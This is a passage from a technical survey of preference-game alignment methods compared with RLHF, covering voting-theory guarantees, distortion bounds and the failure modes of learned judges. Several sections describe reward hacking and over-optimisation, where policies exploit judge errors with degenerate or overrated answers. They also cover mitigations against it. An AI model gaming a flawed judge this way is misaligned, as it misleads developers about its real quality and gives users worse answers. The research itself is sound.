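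Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue for the game from the side of voting theory, where its solution is known as a maximal lottery. Their main example has five people choosing a colour:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

Blue is the first choice of three people out of five, so it is the Condorcet winner and the game's solution. RLHF ranks answers by average win rate, so it chooses red, which wins 7 comparisons across the five people, while blue wins 6 and green wins 2. If green, which nobody puts first, were not on the list, RLHF would choose blue.

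Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. RLHF gave red almost every time, while SPO, the single-learner method from the previous section, gave blue. With green removed, both gave blue. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one, in this case green. The experiment confirms that RLHF and SPO still differ in actual training, at least when the model is choosing among three words.

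Red may still be a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 1/2 and their third at 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. Halpern and colleagues explain that ranking by average win rate favours answers that many people find acceptable, and that critics object to the blandness this encourages. The colour example shows that RLHF can go against a majority's preference, but whether it should depends on how strongly people hold their preferences, which neither method measures.

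The game has a clearer advantage when the same answer appears many times in slightly different words, as often happens among a language model's samples. Adding paraphrases of one answer to the training data can change the scores a reward model gives other answers. Exact duplicates don't affect the game, because they only split the original answer's probability. However, Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the equilibrium, no matter how similar they are.

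### Majority directions and exact values

Nothing forces a developer to use the win probability itself as the payoff. Shi and colleagues replace P(y beats y′) with Ψ(P(y beats y′)), where Ψ can be any function, and work out which choices keep the guarantees. With no exact ties, each condition below is both necessary and sufficient (the last two also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2):

| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
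| --- | --- |
| The solution is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| In addition, the solution is a mixture whenever none exists | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| The solution never leaves the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

Many payoffs meet these conditions. Ψ does not have to increase with the win probability, as long as its values for majorities fall on one side of Ψ(1/2) and its values for minorities on the other. The plain win probability and the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), both satisfy all three conditions.

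The size of a majority does not affect the result in the first row, because the proof never uses it. A player who always gives the Condorcet winner earns at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent. A player who sometimes gives another response earns less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who always gives the Condorcet winner. Always giving the Condorcet winner is therefore the only policy with the best worst case.

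An equilibrium policy never gives answers from outside the Smith set. Suppose a policy sometimes does, and its opponent uses the same policy with those answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. When the first player's answer comes from inside the set, both players are drawing from the same distribution, so the payoff averages Ψ(1/2) by the equality in the third row. When it comes from outside, it loses by a majority to every answer the opponent might give, so the policy earns less than Ψ(1/2) on average. If the policy never gives an answer from the set, the opponent can choose any member and win every comparison by a majority. An equilibrium policy in a symmetric game earns at least Ψ(1/2) against every opponent, so a policy that gives answers from outside the set is not an equilibrium.

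These guarantees still hold if a learned judge reports a 51% majority as 90%, although the error may change the proportions in which the equilibrium mixes the members of the Smith set. If the judge reports that majority as 49%, the winning answer can change. The third row also requires the judge's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1, which several judges in use do not ensure. The game's insensitivity to margins makes it robust, but it also makes the game give A every time to a population that prefers A by 51 to 49.

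Some developers would prefer the model to reflect the split in people's preferences. If 51% of people favour one answer and 49% the other, the model could give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49%. With more than two answers, the corresponding target under the Bradley–Terry model is π(y) ∝ exp r(y). Shi and colleagues call this preference matching and prove that no smooth function Ψ can achieve it.

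Their proof starts from any target policy with probabilities π₁, …, πₙ, all above zero. Answer i earns f(πᵢ/πⱼ) against a different answer j, because under Bradley–Terry a comparison reveals only the ratio of the two target probabilities. An answer earns a constant C against itself. The function f is smooth, and neither f nor C may depend on the target or on the number of answers n. The target must also be the only equilibrium policy. The argument then has four steps:

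1. If the target is the only equilibrium policy, it must earn the same amount against every answer j. So Cπⱼ + Σ πᵢ f(πᵢ/πⱼ), with the sum over all i other than j, has the same value for every j.

2. This has to hold for every possible target. Move a little probability from one answer to another, and the sums for any two opposing answers must change by the same amount. Shi and colleagues show that this is possible only if f(x) + x f′(x) is constant.

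3. That expression is the derivative of x f(x), so f(x) = a + b/x for some constants a and b.

4. With this f, the target earns a + (C + (n − 1)b − a)πⱼ against answer j. The result is the same for every j only if a = C + (n − 1)b. If b is not zero, f depends on n, which the assumptions forbid. If b is zero, every payoff equals C, every policy is an equilibrium, and the target is no longer the only one.

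A payoff that uses n, the number of possible answers, achieves preference matching, but for a language model n is enormous and unknown in practice. The theorem covers the game without a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable penalty could help, as a modified penalty does for RLHF.

### The cost in average value

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose. They scale everyone's values to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose by the noisy rule above, with the same β for all. A method's distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, taken in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means the method may lose half the available value.

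With unlimited data, the game's distortion is exactly

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

No method can guarantee a distortion below D(β) if each person supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF without a KL limit is at most D(β)², and that it is strictly greater than D(β) when there are three or more answers. For large β, D(β) is about β/2, while RLHF's distortion is at least about β.

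| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the game | Upper bound for RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bound for the game follows from its minimax guarantee in a few lines. The curve σ is steepest at zero and flattens out. When a person values one answer more than another by d, the probability of choosing it therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most βd/4 and at least (σ(β) − 1/2)d. Writing U(π) for the average value of a policy's answers, Gölz and colleagues use this to show that

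P(π beats π′) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) U(π) − (σ(β) − 1/2) U(π′)

Now let π be the equilibrium policy and π′ the policy with the highest average value. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy, including π′, so the left side is at least zero. Hence U(π′)/U(π) is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2), which equals D(β). The opponent in this proof, π′, is the policy a developer would choose if everyone's true values were known, not an adversary. The worst-case guarantee still applies to it because it applies to every policy.

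To see why no method can do better, take β = 10 and suppose that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority chooses almost at random. The special answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data can't be used to identify it. Yet its average value is 0.048, while that of each other answer is about 0.0095. A method that has to guess among many answers will almost always miss the special one and get about a fifth of the available value.

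The gap between the two methods widens when the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. The game's bound stays the same, measured against the best policy within that limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, where most of the training comparisons involve one that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the KL limit leaves the policy to choose between those two. If the answers paired in the training data are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given β. The exponential case needs training comparisons quite unlike the reference policy's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF does as badly when the two match.

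So the game loses less than RLHF in the worst case, but not necessarily for every population. In the colour example, RLHF's choice had the higher average under one natural set of values. The guarantee also weakens as people become more consistent. If they always choose the answer they value more, as in the 51–49 example, β is infinite and so is the bound.

### Majority support or average value?

The case for the minimax policy is that people would not prefer any other policy's answers to its answers in a majority of comparisons. This claim relies only on comparisons, which people can make easily, and does not require a common scale for different people's values. The average of 0.745 for answer B in the first example is meaningful only if one person's 1 and another person's 0.6 are on the same scale, and it is hard to know whether they are.

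The case against the minimax guarantee is that a language model has no opponent trying to exploit its choices. A poker player who departs from equilibrium may lose money to an opponent who notices. If a language model gives B in the first example, the only harm is that 51% of people get an answer they like slightly less. A user normally sees one answer, and how much they benefit depends on how good it is. Some people do have an incentive to work against others, for instance by misreporting their preferences to pull the model their way, and Cai and colleagues review games that model this. But the minimax guarantee doesn't protect against misreporting, because it takes the reported preferences as given.

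The objection is right about the aim, but it is better read as a reason to ask people different questions rather than as a reason to return to RLHF, which also cannot measure average value and has a worse guarantee. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also work, and the time someone takes to decide gives some information about how strongly they feel.

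With richer data, a developer would also have to decide whether to maximise the average. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first, for example by maximising the product of people's values instead of their sum.

### More than one answer

The conflict between groups 1 and 2 arises partly because everyone gets the same policy. If the model could tell the groups apart, it could give A to group 1 and B to group 2, for an average value of 0.796, higher than either answer achieves alone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop a version of the game in which the policy sees which groups a user belongs to. The aim is that no group prefers any fixed mixture of answers to the policy's answers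 by a noticeable margin.

If groups don't overlap, a developer could solve one game per group. Overlapping groups are harder, because a user who belongs to several can still receive only one mixture, and K groups can overlap in up to 2^K ways. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm handles all the groups together. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with K, but also increases as the smallest group shrinks. With enough data, the distortion within each group is at most D(β), and it approaches 1 if nearly all the group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows.

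They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person and evaluating it on ratings held back from training. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary game. The method depends on knowing the relevant groups in advance and recognising which group each person belongs to when they use the model.

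Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, assume no knowledge of the user. Their model offers k answers and the user picks one. Sampling k answers from the ordinary equilibrium policy may be no better than sampling one. In the 51–49 example, the policy would produce k copies of A, and a rival that always gave B would still win 49% of comparisons.

Cai and Zheng replace the two-player game with one for k + 1 players. Each player gives one answer, and its payoff is the probability that a user picks that answer as the best of the k + 1. When all the players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium no player can gain by switching policies, so no rival wins more than 1/(k + 1) of the time against k samples from the equilibrium policy. The k samples therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 1/2 for one answer, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for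 nine. No method can guarantee more in general. Other researchers independently developed a multi-player game in which each player's payoff is its average win rate in separate comparisons with the others. Cai and Zheng point out that the ordinary equilibrium policy also solves that game, so in theory the extra players bring no benefit.

Suppose people always choose their favourite and pick at random between identical copies. For k = 2 and the 51–49 population, let p be the probability of giving A in the new equilibrium. A player who gives A must win a third of the time, so p² − 1.53p + 0.53 = 0, which gives p = 1 or p = 0.53. The first is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to B would win 49% of the time, so each player gives A 53% of the time and B 47%. Two samples from this policy include the favourite answer of about 75% of users, compared with 51% for the ordinary equilibrium.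 As k grows, p approaches 0.51, the share of people who prefer A, so in this example the game comes arbitrarily close to matching the population's preferences. Shi and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only payoffs that compare two answers at a time.

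## What happens when the payoff comes from a learned judge?

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) imagined training AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, the way developers train chatbots. People would compare pairs of Go positions and pick the one they liked better. A neural network would learn to imitate about 100,000 of these "vibe checks", and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the network scored highly. Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not have produced a strong player. A position that looks good may not be a winning one. Worse, training would soon find odd positions, unlike any that people had compared, to which the network happened to give a very high score.

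Karpathy wrote that a language model trained for too many steps may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly, so developers stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He still thought RLHF worthwhile, partly because picking the best of several poems is much easier than writing one. He also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards, at scale, in an open domain. This has partly changed. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called training on automatically verifiable rewards, such as those from maths and coding puzzles, a major new stage. For summaries, jokes and advice, the payoff still usually comes from a judge.

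A fallible network is only part of the problem, since AlphaZero also relies on a network's estimate of who is winning. If the network overrates a position, AlphaZero steers towards it and loses games, and training then lowers the estimate. A preference game with a fixed judge has no final result to correct the judge.

### Noise and systematic error

Payoffs in poker are very noisy, since a player can play a hand perfectly and still lose. This noise slows learning but does not change what the program learns, because the average payoff of each choice is correct. The same holds for a judge whose individual verdicts are random but correct on average. The average of 100 such verdicts on a pair has a standard error of at most 0.05, and the average of 10,000 at most 0.005.

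Some careless errors do no harm even though they never average out. Suppose the people who compare answers click the wrong one with probability q, whatever the answers are. Then

P̂(y beats y′) − 1/2 = (1 − 2q) × (P(y beats y′) − 1/2)

Here P is the true preference probability and P̂ is the recorded one. If q = 0.2, a true 70% becomes 62%. Every margin shrinks by the same factor, so the game without a KL penalty keeps the same equilibrium. Shi and colleagues' conditions imply that many other errors in preference strength are also harmless in that game if they don't reverse any majority. With a penalty, the effect is the same as dividing τ by 1 − 2q, so at q = 0.2 a penalty of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.17.

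Systematic error doesn't average out as noise does, because the judge makes the same mistake each time it sees the same pair. Repeating the comparison only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Noise can also become systematic error. A judge trained on a limited set of comparisons fits some of the noise in them, and the resulting errors are fixed once its training ends. The language model's training may then query the judge millions of times without averaging them out.

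### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Suppose the judge's probability is within e of the true one for every pair of answers. Let π̂ be an equilibrium policy of the game with the judge's payoffs. With the judge, it wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival π′:

P̂(π̂ beats π′) ≥ 1/2

Both P̂(π̂ beats π′) and P(π̂ beats π′) are averages over the same pairs of answers, and no pair's values differ by more than e, so

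P(π̂ beats π′) ≥ P̂(π̂ beats π′) − e ≥ 1/2 − e

If the judge is never off by more than 5 percentage points, the trained policy π̂ wins at least 45% of true comparisons against any rival. With a KL penalty, the same bound holds against rivals that are no further from the reference policy than π̂ is. If training stops early and some rival still wins 1/2 + δ of comparisons when the judge decides, the bound becomes 1/2 − e − δ, where e is the judge's maximum error.

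No better bound holds in general. Suppose people prefer B to A with probability 1/2 + e, but the judge scores the two as equal. Then always giving A is an equilibrium under the judge's scores, yet it wins exactly 1/2 − e of comparisons against B judged by people.

The guarantee therefore weakens only slightly, provided the judge's error is small on every pair of possible answers, but nobody can check them all. Developers can measure the average error on a sample, which is much less informative. In the example with three groups and three answers, suppose the judge predicts people's preferences among those answers exactly. Now add a fourth answer, E, perhaps one that is confident and well formatted but wrong. The judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to people preferring E to each of the others, but the true probability is only 0.1.

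In the judge's game, E is a Condorcet winner, so the only equilibrium policy always gives E. Against a rival that never gives E, this policy wins 10% of true comparisons. Suppose E appears in one in 1,000 training pairs. The judge's error is 0.8 on those pairs and zero on the rest, so its average error is 0.0008. A developer who tested the judge on new pairs from the same source would find almost no error.

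The judge's average error is misleading because it weights answers by how often they appear in the data, while training changes how often the policy gives them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that optimisation can concentrate on answers that the judge greatly overrates. If the judge overrates one bad answer enough, the policy gives only that answer, whereas underrating one of many good answers does little harm because the policy gives another good one instead.

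A mild case of this occurred in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which used a reward model trained on whether users gave a chatbot's message a "Love" reaction. Messages that said goodbye affectionately had often received one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when this reward had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% with a large weight. With the large weight, the chatbot sometimes said "bye" repeatedly. In an extreme case, a model can score highly with an automatic judge by giving the same answer to every prompt.

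### Order effects

The preference game assumes that P(y beats y′) = 1 − P(y′ beats y). Suppose a judge finds two answers equally good but picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. Each answer then wins 60% of the time when it comes first, so the two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If each player's payoff is its chance of winning when its own answer comes first, the game is no longer constant-sum, and the proof that one learner can replace two no longer applies.

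Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often this happens. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had thirteen language models judge every pair in both orders, with ties allowed. In an easy version, the six answers came from six models of different strength. In a hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to self-play, where a model competes with a copy of itself. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted:

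| Judge | Answers from six models | Six answers from one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of the questions. A different student judged each order, so these figures also include ordinary disagreement between people. The models' figures include some randomness as well as order effects. The models date from 2025, and the stronger judges were generally more consistent, so the best current models may do better.

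Answer order seems to matter much less in *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), where swapping the answers changed three judges' agreement with people by about two percentage points or less. The two findings are compatible, because a swap can reverse many verdicts and leave overall agreement almost unchanged if about as many become right as become wrong.

A developer can restore the missing property by asking for both orders. If P̂(y, y′) is the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first, the payoff becomes

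Q(y beats y′) = (P̂(y, y′) + 1 − P̂(y′, y))/2

Q(y beats y′) and Q(y′ beats y) now always add up to 1, but this takes twice as many calls to the judge. The game can be constant-sum and still give the model nothing to learn from. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer gives Q = 1/2 for every pair.

### Cycles that come from the judge

The main argument for using a preference game instead of a reward model was that people's pooled preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Automatic judges also produce cycles, for reasons unrelated to people's preferences.

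*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two models to judge answers from sets of three language models, and averaged over both orders of the answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three pairs are circular.

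Newer judges have the same fault. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results on particular prompts can be much worse than the average. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, and on the worst document for one judge, 17 of the 56 possible sets of three summaries formed cycles.

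Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged the verdicts over all prompts. This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for training, because the preference game has a separate equilibrium for each prompt. Cycles are most common with weak judges. With better judges, they are most common among answers of similar quality. This pattern suggests error more than real structure in people's preferences.

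If a learned judge's errors create a preference cycle that people don't have, the equilibrium policy can give a bad answer often. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.7. The judge matches people on the first two pairs but gives C a 0.55 probability of beating A. The equilibrium policy under this judge gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, so the worst answer is as common as the best. If people compared this policy with one that always gives A, it would win only 40% of the time.

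A reward model trained on the same verdicts does better. If the three answers are equally common in the data, the average win rates of A, B and C are 0.517, 0.5 and 0.483, so A gets the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score always gives A. Because a reward model can't represent a cycle, it filters out cycles caused by the judge's mistakes, but it also misses circular preferences that people really have.

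Some evidence for this filtering effect comes from evaluation. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between every pair of their 20 models. The resulting ranking correlated 96.4% with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes, compared with 95.0% for a ranking by win rate against a single baseline model. Part of this gain may simply come from using many more comparisons.

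*Voting with the Graph* (2025) goes further and filters out cyclic verdicts before training, on the assumption that they are mostly measurement error. The paper acknowledges that this could discard genuine circular preferences. To tell the two apart, developers would need enough human comparisons of the same answers, and they use an automatic judge in large part to avoid collecting those.

### Length and style

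Jahan and colleagues also compared judges' choices between long-form answers with those of humans. GPT-4o agreed with people 69% of the time, barely more than the 68% for a simple statistical model that used nine measures of answer quality. In 248 of its 419 disagreements with people, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter, while the reverse was true in the other 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar imbalance, 248 to 184, and Llama 4 Scout a smaller one, 232 to 199.

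Some of the human labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so not every disagreement is the judge's mistake. If longer answers are usually better, noisy labels could produce part of the imbalance. But even a small real bias matters in a game. If the judge prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers 51% of the time, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always gives the longer one.

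Asking for a comparison may make such biases worse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) told judges to assess only whether an answer followed the user's instructions. Assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed them more in head-to-head comparisons than when they scored each answer separately. The judges also tended not to call a tie between answers of matched quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale. It still picked winners when it compared them, and its choices often changed when the comparison was repeated. A preference game needs comparisons, so it is more directly exposed to these problems than a method that uses separate scores.

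### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a closely related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

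The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose GPT-4o awards its student 60% of comparisons and Gemini awards the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

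For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues then varied how the teacher and the judge were related, and how the student learned:

| Condition | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Teacher and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series | 2.8% |
| Student learns from the teacher's comparisons (DPO) | 5.2% |
| Student only sees examples in its prompt | −2.7% |

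The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A small classifier could identify the student with 82% accuracy, so the answers did have a recognisable style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The DPO result is closest to a preference game, where the model learns from a judge's verdicts rather than from text the judge wrote. The 5.2% effect is modest, but it comes from a single round of training, and self-play repeats that training. Leakage also affects evaluation. If the judge that evaluates a model is related to the one that trained it, both may reward the same style, and the win rate will overstate how much people like the answers.

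### Overconfident verdicts on similar answers

As self-play continues, a model's answers to a prompt may become more alike, so more of the judge's win probabilities should be close to 50%. But Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM, a small preference model often used with SPPO, frequently gives extreme win probabilities to answers that mean almost the same thing.

Such confidence would affect SPPO's training even though it would not change which answer wins a majority, because SPPO uses the size of the win rate as its training target. With a step size of 1, an answer with a 95% win rate should become exp(0.45) ≈ 1.57 times as likely, and a near-copy with a 5% win rate should become 0.64 times as likely. The model has to learn to treat two nearly identical answers very differently, and may do so by picking up an accidental feature of the wording.

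Chen and colleagues shrink the target according to how similar the answers are:

P̂_c = 1/2 + (1 − S)(P̂ − 1/2)

S is a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a separate text-embedding model. At S = 0.9, the correction changes a win rate of 95% to 54.5%. S is the same whichever answer comes first, so the corrected probabilities for a pair still add up to 1 and the game remains constant-sum. S-SPPO also adds a penalty that keeps the language model's internal representations of the two answers apart.

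The experiments used about 60,000 prompts in three rounds, with five sampled answers per prompt and PairRM as the judge. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Benchmark and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench, SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| MT-Bench, S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard, SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Arena-Hard, S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
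| AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, S-SPPO | 31.3 | 37.1 | 41.0 |

MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten. The other two benchmarks report win rates, and AlpacaEval adjusts its own for length. SPPO's scores fell on two benchmarks and rose on the third, while S-SPPO's rose on all three.

The fall of 1.2 points on Arena-Hard is small for a test of 500 questions, though Chen and colleagues call it a "severe performance collapse". Mistral 7B improved under plain SPPO, from 7.21 to 7.59 on MT-Bench and from 18.7 to 23.3 on Arena-Hard. The experiment that tested the two parts of the correction separately used AlpacaEval, where SPPO was not declining. Shrinking the targets raised the final win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, the representation penalty raised it to 45.2%, and both together raised it to 47.5% (with a different judge from the one in the table). The correction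 seems to help, but the evidence that overconfidence caused the decline is indirect.

The correction also assumes that similar answers are about equally good. But two solutions to an equation may differ only in a minus sign that makes one of them wrong, and a confident verdict between them would then be right.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score with the judge keeps rising while its true quality stops improving or falls. The standard evidence comes from reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. As they optimised harder against a weaker model, performance under the stronger one could eventually decline. This happened with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring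 one.

In May 2026 researchers at Apple worked out the cost exactly for RLHF with a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare the best policy for the true reward r*, here π*, with the best policy for a learned reward. Let N(y) be the error in the learned reward for answer y. From the RLHF solution, the policy for the learned reward is

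π(y) ∝ π*(y) exp(N(y)/τ)

The error therefore enters through an exponential. With τ = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its relative probability by exp(5) ≈ 148, and with τ = 0.05 the factor is about 22,000. An equivalent way to write their formula for the loss in true reward is

loss = −Cov(r*, exp(N/τ)) / average of exp(N/τ)

where the covariance and the average are over answers from π*. If the learned reward overrates every answer by the same amount, the covariance is zero and nothing is lost. The loss is large when the most overrated answers are the bad ones.

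The equilibrium of the preference game with a KL penalty has a similar formula, with a win rate in place of the reward. Since a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the judge can multiply one answer's probability relative to another's by at most exp(1/τ). A reward has no such ceiling. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training captures which answer people prefer but not how much they prefer it, so the error in the score can grow without limit even when the model fits its data perfectly. The ceiling gives the game a real but limited advantage, because with τ = 0.1 it is again about 22,000, which is high enough for an answer like E to take over.

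There is much less direct evidence of over-optimisation in preference games. The SPPO results fit the pattern, but they don't trace a full curve of judged and true quality, and the benchmarks rely on language models as judges. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) observes that Nash learning from human feedback and its successors optimise win rates under a fixed preference model. These methods replace the score with a comparison, but they still depend on the accuracy of the model that supplies it.

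### KL penalties, panels and fresh labels

A KL penalty can keep E out, if it is strong enough. Suppose the training pairs come from the reference policy. If E appears in one pair in 1,000, the reference policy gives it about once in 2,000 answers. With the judge, E's win rate is always about 0.4 higher than that of the other answers, however common E has become: 0.9 against about 0.5 when the opponent gives another answer, and 0.5 against 0.1 when the opponent gives E. The equilibrium formula therefore multiplies E's odds by exp(0.4/τ):

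| τ | How often the equilibrium policy gives E | True win rate against the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 26% |
| 0.03 | 99.7% | 10% |

The change is abrupt, and a developer who has only the judge's verdicts will see the win rate improve with each row of the table. Stopping early works in a similar way. With the basic low-regret update and a step size of 1, E's odds grow by a factor of exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49 per round, so E makes up half of all answers after about 19 rounds.

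The penalty is less useful against a small bias towards a common kind of answer. Suppose the reference policy gives a long answer half the time, people don't care about length, and the judge prefers the long answer with probability 0.6. At τ = 0.1, the value that almost eliminated E, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 73%. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent much of the improvement that developers want, because the formula treats a genuine advantage of the same size the same way.

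Averaging several judges can correct individual mistakes. If one of five judges gives E a win rate of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.1, the average is 0.26 and the equilibrium excludes E. But if three of the five make the same mistake, the average is 0.58, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium gives E every time. For reward models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n of them shrinks the gap between the policy's true reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models are independent and that their errors cancel on average. If every model scores long answers too highly, so does their average, and the paper leaves that case open.

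Judges seem to share weaknesses. Jahan and colleagues used an automatic attack to find small spelling changes that fooled one small model, and the same changes reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11%. Feng and colleagues found that on the hard questions, panels of three judges contradicted themselves only 2% to 4% less often than their best member. Asking a judge to write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair reduced contradictions more, by about 16%. Feng and colleagues' tests measured consistency, so they don't show whether the judgments were correct.

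A cautious developer might use the most pessimistic judge's verdict instead of the average. This works for scores, but in a preference game it breaks the constant-sum property. If two judges give y win rates of 0.4 and 0.7 against y′, the pessimistic win rates are 0.4 for y and 0.3 for y′, which add up to 0.7 instead of 1.

Another cautious approach is to change the training objective. Horwitz and colleagues warn that a good average win rate can hide systematic failure on some prompts or for some groups of people, and they give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. Their method still takes its probabilities from the same preference model, so it would not expose E, which looks safe in every comparison.

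Fresh human labels can correct the judge's error. Once the policy starts giving E, people can compare E with other answers, and the judge can learn from those comparisons that E loses. The labels correct the judge much as a lost game corrects AlphaZero's network. Karpathy's objection was that training would then find another adversarial answer, and each one requires a new round of labelling. The judge improves faster if learning about E also corrects its judgments of similar answers.

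Developers can search for such answers before the policy finds them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* describes active learning methods that send people the comparisons a model is least certain about. These methods could easily miss E, because the judge is wrong about it with 90% confidence. The paper also describes Adv-RM, a 2025 method that trains a model to write answers that one reward model scores highly but another does not. This method could find E if the second reward model does not make the same mistake.

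## Do the convergence proofs apply to a trained language model?

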